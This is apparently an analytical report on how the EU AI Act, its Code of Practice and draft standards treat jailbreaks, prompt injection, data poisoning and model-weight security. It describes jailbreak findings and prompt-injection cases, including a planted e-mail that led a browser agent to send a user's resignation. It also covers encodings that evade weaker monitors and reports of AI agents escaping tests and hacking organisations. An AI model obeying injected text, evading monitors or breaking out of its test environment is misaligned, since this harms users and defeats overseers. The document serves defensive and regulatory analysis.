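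Results from 2026 give little reason to think this has changed. The institute developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks), reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol cheaply therefore showed only that its own attacks did not work.

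Claude Fable 5 was the other model that held up in FAR.AI's tests. Shortly after its launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, and US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model, according to CybersecAsia. Anthropic restored the model with an updated classifier that it says blocks this jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks unreported jailbreaks.

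Estimates based on human working hours may also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that a fully automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. As of late November 2026, that was the latest post about jailbreaks on the institute's research blog. The evidence that attacks still succeed is strong up to the GPT-5.6 generation, but none of these outside jailbreak tests covered GPT-6 Astra.

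### How often prompt injection succeeds

Prompt injection is easier to score than a jailbreak because a tester can check whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. Bengio and his co-authors report that attack success rates fell during 2025, although sophisticated attacks still worked. In one public contest, 464 participants found successful attacks on all 13 frontier models tested, and success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

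The figures below are Anthropic's published results for its Claude Opus models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from the Japanese site TechFeed for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs or helped develop two of the tests.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
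|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, newer test | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, newer test | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |

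The fall from 63% to 2.0% exaggerates the progress because the figures come from different tests and are not comparable. Results also depend on where the model works. In two results from February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed most of the time, given enough attempts, when it operated a graphical interface. An attack success rate is therefore of little use without the setting and the number of attempts.

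Opus 5, from July 2026, has the best results. No attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios are typical, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The newer Gray Swan test, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. An attacker who studies Opus 5 and designs new attacks for it might succeed more often than a ready-made set does.

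Some of the improvement comes from safeguards around the model. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards then in use lowered this only to 7.6%, and improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For the older Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%, which is below the rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

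This limits what the seller of the CV tool can conclude from a system card. A licence for the model may not include the safeguards in the laboratory's own browser product, and reading CVs is a different task from browsing. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The seller can't work out from this comparison alone how often a hidden instruction would change a ranking, and has to test the finished tool to find out.

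### Two opinions on whether it can be solved

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both addressed prompt injection in December 2025. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people, considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

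OpenAI nevertheless expects to keep reducing the risk. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent by trial and error, and gave this attacker access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one successful attack, a planted e-mail caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it discovered and released the new version to all users. It hopes to find weaknesses before criminals do, which requires its attacker to find the same attacks that criminals will.

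David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had argued two weeks earlier that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but David C believes they can't fully repair a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

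Opus 5's results came seven months later and are better than either statement might suggest. They don't refute the statements, which concern every possible attack, because a test covers only a sample. OpenAI's caution deserves some weight because it had a commercial reason to claim more for its own product. But neither organisation offered a proof, and a risk that nobody can eliminate may still become small enough for many uses.

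### Why filters cannot catch everything

A trained classifier is harder to evade than a list of blocked phrases because it can recognise rewordings it has never seen. Three broader arguments also apply to classifiers.

One limit on filters comes from the theory of computation. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has some given property, such as printing a particular text. Language models can write programs, so no filter can always decide whether an answer will produce forbidden material when somebody runs it. The proof assumes no limit on a program's length or running time, and it rules out only a filter that is right every time. A filter can avoid the problem by blocking every program it fails to analyse, but it would then block a lot of harmless code.

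A more practical argument is that a filter that reads all traffic has to use much less compute than the model it protects, so it is usually less capable. If the user and the model can communicate in a form that the filter can't decode, harmful content looks like noise to the filter. Encryption is the extreme case, since no known efficient program can distinguish a well-encrypted message from random characters without the key. The argument assumes that the model can decode the text, that the filter can't, and that the filter lets unreadable text through. The UK AI Security Institute warns of a milder version, in which a more capable model is easier to attack because it can read a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't.

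Anthropic's newer design narrows this gap. The exchange classifier checks both sides of the conversation, and the probe uses the protected model's internal activations, which may reflect content that the model has decoded. Cunningham and colleagues also found that disguising a request often makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. These are only practical obstacles, however, and a more capable model may lose less accuracy to the same disguise.

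Harmless answers can also be combined to cause harm. A chemistry student might reasonably ask any one of twenty questions whose answers together amount to a dangerous plan. If a filter checks one exchange at a time, nothing in any of them justifies blocking it. The attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, so this method helps experts more than novices. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. That could help when all the questions come from one account, but the attacker can use several accounts or several companies' models.

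### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

As with backdoors, a provider can limit the damage that a manipulated model does. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI restrictions on a system's actions and passes on the rule that while a model processes text from a person, it should have only that person's privileges. A model reading a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the stranger could do.

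CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts a similar idea into practice by separating planning from reading. David C lists their work among the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. In the CV tool, it could work like this:

1. One model sees only the recruiter's request and writes a short program. The program opens each CV, extracts the candidate's degree and years of experience, calculates a score and sorts the list.
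2. A second model reads the CVs. It has no tools and can only fill in the fields that the program requests.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before any action with outside effects, this software checks a fixed rule, for example that applicants' data must never go to an address found in a CV.

Suppose a candidate hides an instruction to e-mail all the applications to a competitor. The planning model never reads it, and the model that reads it can't send e-mail. The attack fails however the candidate words it, so the protection extends to attacks nobody has invented yet. This guarantee depends on correct software, rules that cover the dangerous actions, and a trustworthy request from the recruiter.

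Microsoft has developed a related approach called FIDES, which is meant to block indirect prompt injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data as trusted or untrusted, passes the label on to everything computed from that data, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data.

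Such designs make an agent less useful. If the system has to fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text, a user can't tell it to "read my accountant's e-mail and do what she asks", because the steps are in the e-mail. The rule about privileges has a similar drawback, and its author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as The Record reports. A system can instead ask the user to confirm risky actions, as OpenAI's browser agent does before it completes a purchase or sends an e-mail. But people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading what they approve.

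Separating planning from reading also protects a system's actions better than its answers. In the CV tool, the second model could still obey a hidden instruction and report a doctorate that the candidate doesn't have. The software would put the doctorate in the correct field and move the candidate up the list without breaking any rule. Article 15(5) covers attempts to change a system's outputs as well as its use, so a design that only prevents forbidden actions leaves part of the duty unmet. The seller could have the tool show the recruiter the passage behind each extracted qualification, and a recruiter who looked for the doctorate on the visible page would not find it.

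## What the most capable general-purpose models must do

The laboratory that licenses a language model to the seller of the CV tool also has duties under Article 55 if the model is classified as having systemic risk. These duties are meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so a laboratory could meet all of them and still supply a model that follows an instruction hidden in a CV.

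### The four duties

Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including those that come from developing the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
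- ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The adversarial testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks. A provider has to check whether testers can get the model to give instructions for a nerve agent, but hardly whether they can make it insult someone. The article sets no score for the model to reach and did not come with a list of "standardised protocols". The Commission has yet to request standards for general-purpose models. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want the industry to take the lead on such standards.

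*Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, adds that providers should test the model, particularly before they first place it on the market. They may use internal or independent external testers, "as appropriate". The duties apply whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product such as a chatbot.

### Whether "cybersecurity" includes jailbreaks

Cybersecurity in Article 55 chiefly means preventing people from obtaining or using the model without authorisation. *Recital 115*, on the same European Commission site, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing the model's weights (its parameters), algorithms, servers and data sets, for example with access controls and security policies.

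However, the recital says that cybersecurity protection should consider "circumvention of safety measures", which is a fair description of a jailbreak. A customer who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent has circumvented its safety measures without breaking into anything. The recital also refers to "malicious use" alongside attacks, and many jailbreaks are intended for malicious use. Nolte and colleagues' view that jailbreaks are a cybersecurity matter under Article 15 supports including them here.

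However, the recital's remedies would do little against a paying customer who uses a clever prompt. The recital's phrase "safety measures" could also mean the measures that protect the servers, and the recital is not binding in itself.

The Code of Practice follows the narrower reading. Its security commitment covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. The Code puts jailbreaks under a separate commitment on safety mitigations, whose stated legal basis includes recital 114 but not recital 115.

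Whether the Code's security commitment covers jailbreaks makes little practical difference, because the duties to test and mitigate already apply to any jailbreak that could lead to a systemic risk. It does matter for weaker models. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. If the commitment covered jailbreaks, the exemption would apply to them too.

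### A model's developer and a product's seller

Under Article 15, the seller of the CV tool must ensure that it is resilient for its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its provider has to consider what people could do with it anywhere in the Union.

Unlike Article 15(5), Article 55 does not name any attack techniques. The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives examples of adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove its refusals), but never mentions prompt injection. A hidden instruction that moves one applicant up a shortlist is not a systemic risk, although the same weakness in an agent that controls thousands of computers might become one.

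The seller of the CV tool also learns little from the laboratory's compliance work. The detailed report on the model goes to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and the provider may remove anything from it that would weaken the model's safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

### How the Code of Practice works

Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security concerns Article 55. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out ten commitments and note that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore still find that a company broke the law even though it followed the Code.

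Before it places a model on the market, a signatory goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
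3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, it adds safeguards or security measures and starts again.

In the third step, the signatory defines "tiers" for each of the four listed risks, based on what the model can do. A tier for biological risk might begin where the model can guide a novice through a step that used to require a trained specialist. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the possibility that somebody may circumvent its safeguards. It may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

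Each signatory sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must justify them in a document called a Framework, which it gives to the AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe. Two laboratories with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite decisions while each following its own Framework.

### Safeguards under attack

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must consider how they release the model. This matters most for open models, which anyone can run without filters or refusals. If a model would be dangerous without refusal training, a signatory that publishes its parameters could hardly call that training sufficiently robust. The signatory could instead restrict the model to vetted users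 or remove dangerous material from the training data, both of which the Code lists as example mitigations.

The signatory must also test whether its safeguards work. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it. The signatory must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Suppose a laboratory concludes that its model could help someone make a toxin but that an output classifier reduces the risk enough to release the model. The decision then depends mostly on the classifier, so a few hundred old jailbreaks from the internet would be a poor test of it.

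The chapter requires testers measuring what a model can do to match the skill of the people who might misuse it in the scenario in question. If the scenario involves a well-funded group, giving up after an afternoon of testing does not meet the requirement. This comes close to requiring adaptive attacks, though the chapter does not use that term.

The Code's "state of the art" is also stricter than the *generally acknowledged* one that applies to high-risk systems. It means the forefront of research and technology, which "goes beyond best practice", so a signatory can't defend an outdated test by pointing out that its competitors use it too.

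### Who tests, for how long and with what access

The results of adversarial tests depend heavily on who runs them, so Appendix 3.4 sets requirements for the testers as well as the tests. Each team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it examines. Suitable qualifications include a doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having developed a widely used evaluation method.

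Where appropriate, teams get access to the model's internals, including its gradients, which help in designing attacks. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing it with the released version shows how much of the released model's safety comes from its safeguards and how much from lack of ability.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Five people working eight hours a day could put in 800 hours in that time. The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took only six hours, but Anthropic's testers spent about twice the 800 hours on its newest classifiers and found one serious weakness. For the best-defended products, a test of the suggested length may therefore find nothing and reveal little about what a more patient attacker would achieve.

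Recital 114 leaves the choice between internal and external testers open, but the Code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the whole process, which the signatory may show partly with quick benchmarks. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

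"Independent" means the evaluator does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. A firm that gets most of its income from one laboratory's contracts would probably not count as independent of that laboratory, even if it is honest.

Testing continues after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. This gives some protection to people who discover jailbreaks, but only if the provider has already accepted them as evaluators under its own criteria.

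### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can get around its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model, and the provider cannot take the copy back. A jailbreak gives an attacker less control, because the provider may notice it, close the account and update the safeguards.

The Code therefore first requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors its measures should stop. These must include insiders, who may be employees, spies or AI models acting from inside the company, and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with extensive attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company.

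Appendix 4 then lists measures to meet the goal. Besides routine precautions such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates, it includes the following:

- The signatory keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and gets an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
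- Where appropriate, it uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights while the model is running, even from people who administer the machine.
- It limits the amount of data that can leave through interfaces with access to the weights.
- It checks the background of employees who could get at the weights, and runs models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out.
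- It tests these defences with simulated attacks and has a security team that responds to alerts.

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the servers can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model out takes 200 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing the theft.

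Under Appendix 4, signatories should also check training data for signs of tampering, to guard against insider sabotage. This is the Code's main measure against data poisoning, but a modest one, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may introduce the measures in stages as its model becomes more capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office accepts that signatories may need some time to put the security measures fully in place.

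The Code refers providers to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels for model weights, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the one below. *Security*, a talk that FAR.AI published, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 as protection against a state that has made the company a priority target.

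Under the Code, every signatory must plan for attackers who correspond closely to those in RAND's level 3. Signatories only have to report how far their measures agree with standards or guidance such as RAND's, though, and the Code does not require level 3 by name.

It does not name states either. A signatory must include "other expected threat actors" and consider how capable its models are and will become. If a model could help a country's cyber forces, its provider should probably expect that country to try to steal it, but the Code leaves that judgement to the provider. Protecting a model against a determined state is far more demanding than anything listed in Appendix 4.

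Recital 115 mentions algorithms as well as weights, and algorithms are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that knowledge of how to build a model is spread over source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to attack such knowledge and proposes five levels of protection for it too. The Code relies on encryption and limits on outgoing data to protect weights, but these would not stop a researcher from describing a training method to a friend.

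### Where the Code gives numbers

The chapter contains plenty of numbers, but most of them are deadlines or describe procedures.

| Subject | What the Code specifies | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers on the weights | Insiders, and groups with up to €1 million | Whether to plan for states |
| Access to the weights | A check of permissions at least every six months | How many people have access |
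| Time for testers | At least 20 business days for most tests | The size of the team and its computing budget |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No figure | What is "sufficiently robust" |
| Acceptable risk | At least one tier above the current model | The tiers, the safety margin and the limit |
| Reporting to the AI Office | An update at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Which other changes are material enough for an update |

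A fixed limit on the success rate of jailbreaks would be easier to enforce, but it might not be an improvement, because a provider could meet a limit of 1% by choosing an easy test. Samwald and colleagues instead require tests with "high scientific and technical rigour". Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results, and the results must be informative about the model's behaviour outside the laboratory. An expert at the AI Office can use these criteria to criticise a weak test, but a company cannot tell from them in advance whether its safeguards are good enough.

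The signatories' most precise commitments are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. If it learns on 20 March that someone copied the weights in January, its first report is due by 25 March.

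A jailbreak that harms nobody is not on this list, but it may still count as a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can require a signatory to reassess its risks and update its report to the AI Office.

### Who signed

The European Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the safety and security chapter affects only the few that offer models with systemic risk. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only that chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

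Meta has declined to sign the Code because it considers it a restriction on innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Article 55 still applies to Meta if it provides a model with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. It gives up some legal certainty but avoids detailed promises that the AI Office could hold against it.

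### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its tools include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also demand that a provider reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict or withdraw a model, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting by the German trade site etailment. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it.

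Fines under Article 101 have the same general ceiling as those for breaches of Article 15. For a large company that is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €900 million on a turnover of €30 billion. For models already on the market when the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2027, a year later than for newer models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a reposted Commission announcement. Most of the leading models of late 2026 came out after the cut-off, so they do not get the extra year.

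The AI Office had about 140 staff before its powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission then added 38 people and opened a channel for employees to report violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The office still has few people to check the safeguards of several laboratories that release new models every few months.

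It sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date is more plausible.

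The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

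It is less clear than press coverage suggested whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but also says that where the AI Office supervises AI *systems*, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though a misleading answer can lead to a fine. A request by formal decision carries more weight. According to Mätzler, the August requests to *model* providers were titled "Simple request for information". If the same distinction applies to models, a company could not have been fined just for failing to answer. It would have gained little by staying silent, since the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

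### Models that escape from a test

The most serious dispute so far concerns models that attacked other companies during internal tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into three organisations. Both companies informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, a Reuters report. The Commission asked both for details in October.

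By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources expected the proceedings to start in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that the replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty so far.

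Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

The Act's wording supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would be odd if nothing before launch counted. The official's argument also has a weakness, because "placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time, and an agent that breaks into a company has not been made available to that company in any ordinary sense.

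The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped model was a new version of one the company already sold. The Code treats versions of a model together for most purposes, and signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout the lifecycle, including development before release. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, but two signatories would find it awkward to argue that their tests were not open to outside scrutiny.

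### A system card that reports a bypass

A real disclosure is the easiest basis for judging whether weak safeguards breach Article 55. OpenAI signed the Code. According to Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found before launch. OpenAI blocked them and released the model.

The Code requires this kind of openness. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes all its safety mitigations and their limitations. The report must also include the results of relevant tests and any available reports by the external evaluators involved. Publishing a system card, which is a separate document for the public, does not replace the Model Report. If OpenAI had left the institute's findings out of the Model Report, it would clearly have failed to follow the Code.

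However, disclosing a weak safeguard does not make it sufficient. The signatory still has to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Virkkunen told reporters that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She was talking about companies' warnings in general, but her remark could easily apply to a laboratory that knows its safeguards can fail.

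Taken literally, that position would keep almost every leading model off the market, since the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025. The Code was evidently not meant to have this effect. It calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently" robust, and for a safety margin in case somebody circumvents them, which would be pointless if every circumvention were a breach.

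Whether a provider complied should therefore depend on how much its decision to release the model relied on the safeguard that failed. If the model could not give an attacker much help even without safeguards, a jailbreak adds little risk. If it could, the provider needs other reasons to consider the risk acceptable, such as evidence that finding a jailbreak takes experts many hours, that monitoring usually catches them while they try, and that the provider can block a new method within a day. A provider would find it very hard to argue that it complied if its model gives real help with serious attacks and its only safeguard fails against a method anyone can look up.

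Blocking the reported jailbreaks is not enough by itself to meet this test. The Code requires signatories to consider how likely a safeguard's effectiveness is to change, and the institute had warned that similar attacks probably existed. OpenAI would have to explain why the risk was acceptable even if somebody found another jailbreak. Only the AI Office can read the Model Report containing OpenAI's full justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes this explanation.

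The Code is also much more specific about preventing theft of the weights than about preventing jailbreaks. Providers must protect the weights against a group with a budget of €1 million, but the Code sets no similar figure for safeguards, which FAR.AI bypassed for far less money in some leading models. Some of the difference makes sense, because a provider can respond to a jailbreak but can't recover stolen weights. However, a person who needs only a few dangerous answers has no reason to steal the model if a jailbreak provides them for a small fraction of the cost.

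## What the draft standards would count as conformity

For high-risk systems, harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that the Code of Practice leaves to each signatory. CEN and CENELEC have made parts of two relevant drafts public, one on cybersecurity and one on risk management. Both drafts set out steps for the provider, but the public parts do not specify how often an attack may succeed.

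### How a standard gains legal effect

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission explains that, before citing a standard, it checks that the text accurately reflects the law. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

When the Commission cites a standard, the burden of proof shifts from the seller to the authority. Suppose an authority receives complaints that hidden instructions in CVs change the CV tool's rankings. If the seller followed a standard that the Commission has not cited, it can offer this as evidence but must still show that its defences are appropriate. If the Commission has cited the standard, the authority must show that the tool breaches Article 15 even though the seller followed the standard.

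Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that the standard covers. The draft cybersecurity standard deals with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to conventional security standards. A seller who followed it fully would therefore gain no presumption of conformity for the protection of administrators' passwords, for example. The link between Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act could fill this gap for products that fall under both laws.

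### How much of the cybersecurity draft is public

The draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282. Its enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and the public can comment, began in May 2026. The free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. For clauses 4 to 12 and all the annexes, which make up more than two thirds of the document, it gives only titles and page numbers. Any statement below about the content of those clauses is therefore an inference from their titles.

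The full draft costs at least €149.80 in Germany, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute. Tamponi and colleagues point out that researchers who can't read the official definition of robustness because of such restrictions often use their own.

### From circumstances to measures

The clause titles describe a chain of steps. For the CV tool, it might look like this:

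1. Circumstances (clause 6): The provider describes what the tool is for, which parts need protection and how it operates. Strangers upload files, and a language model reads them.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): The model can't reliably tell the recruiter's instructions from text in a CV.
3. Threats (clause 8): A candidate may hide an instruction in a file.
4. Risks (clause 9): The provider estimates how likely this is and how much harm it would do, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
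5. Measures (clause 10): The provider strips invisible text from files and lets the model return only a score.
6. Tests and documents (clauses 11 and 12): The provider checks whether the measures work and records the results.

Clauses 7 and 8 each contain a sub-clause on links to the other steps, so an auditor should be able to trace any measure to the weakness it addresses. This would make it harder for a provider to submit a long list of precautions that have little to do with the product's weaknesses.

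Under the draft, the provider is supposed to feed the results into its general risk management, which the other draft, prEN 18228, covers, rather than into a separate process. The JRC had asked for close coordination between the cybersecurity standard and related ones, with cross-references where appropriate. But prEN 18282 has no "normative references", which would make other documents binding on anyone who follows the standard.

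One of its definitions fits badly with the purpose of the Act. A note on cybersecurity risk refers to threats that exploit vulnerabilities and "thereby cause harm to an organization". The committee adapted it from ISO/IEC 27000, part of a family of standards for protecting an organisation's own information. If a rival manipulates the CV tool and a better-qualified applicant loses an interview, the applicant is harmed, but the employer may never notice a loss. The JRC had warned that international AI standards tend to protect organisations, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft's introduction mentions harm to all three, so the committee may have overlooked the note.

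### Five steps for each attack

Clause 10 covers each item in Article 15(5) separately: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Each has sub-clauses called "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control", after the verbs in the Act. Only "detect" and "control" have public definitions. A "detect" measure identifies attacks and attempted attacks, during both training and use. A "control" measure limits the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

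The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

| Step | Forged hiring records in the CV tool's training data | Altered scans sent to an insurer's diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Only two named employees can add records | The scanner signs every image digitally |
| Detect | Software looks for groups of suspiciously similar records | Software checks the signatures |
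| Respond | The provider stops retraining and warns its customers | The insurer holds the claim and asks a radiologist |
| Resolve | The provider deletes the forgeries and retrains the model | The insurer removes the sender's access and reviews past claims |
| Control | Recruiters regularly check a sample of rejected CVs | A person always approves expensive treatments |

Several of these measures are organisational. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, which left open whether providers also need rules for their staff. The draft's scope covers both kinds of measure, and its definition of a control includes organisational ones. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, providers who want the presumption of conformity will probably need both technical and organisational measures. However, judging by its title, the annex on organisational controls only recommends them.

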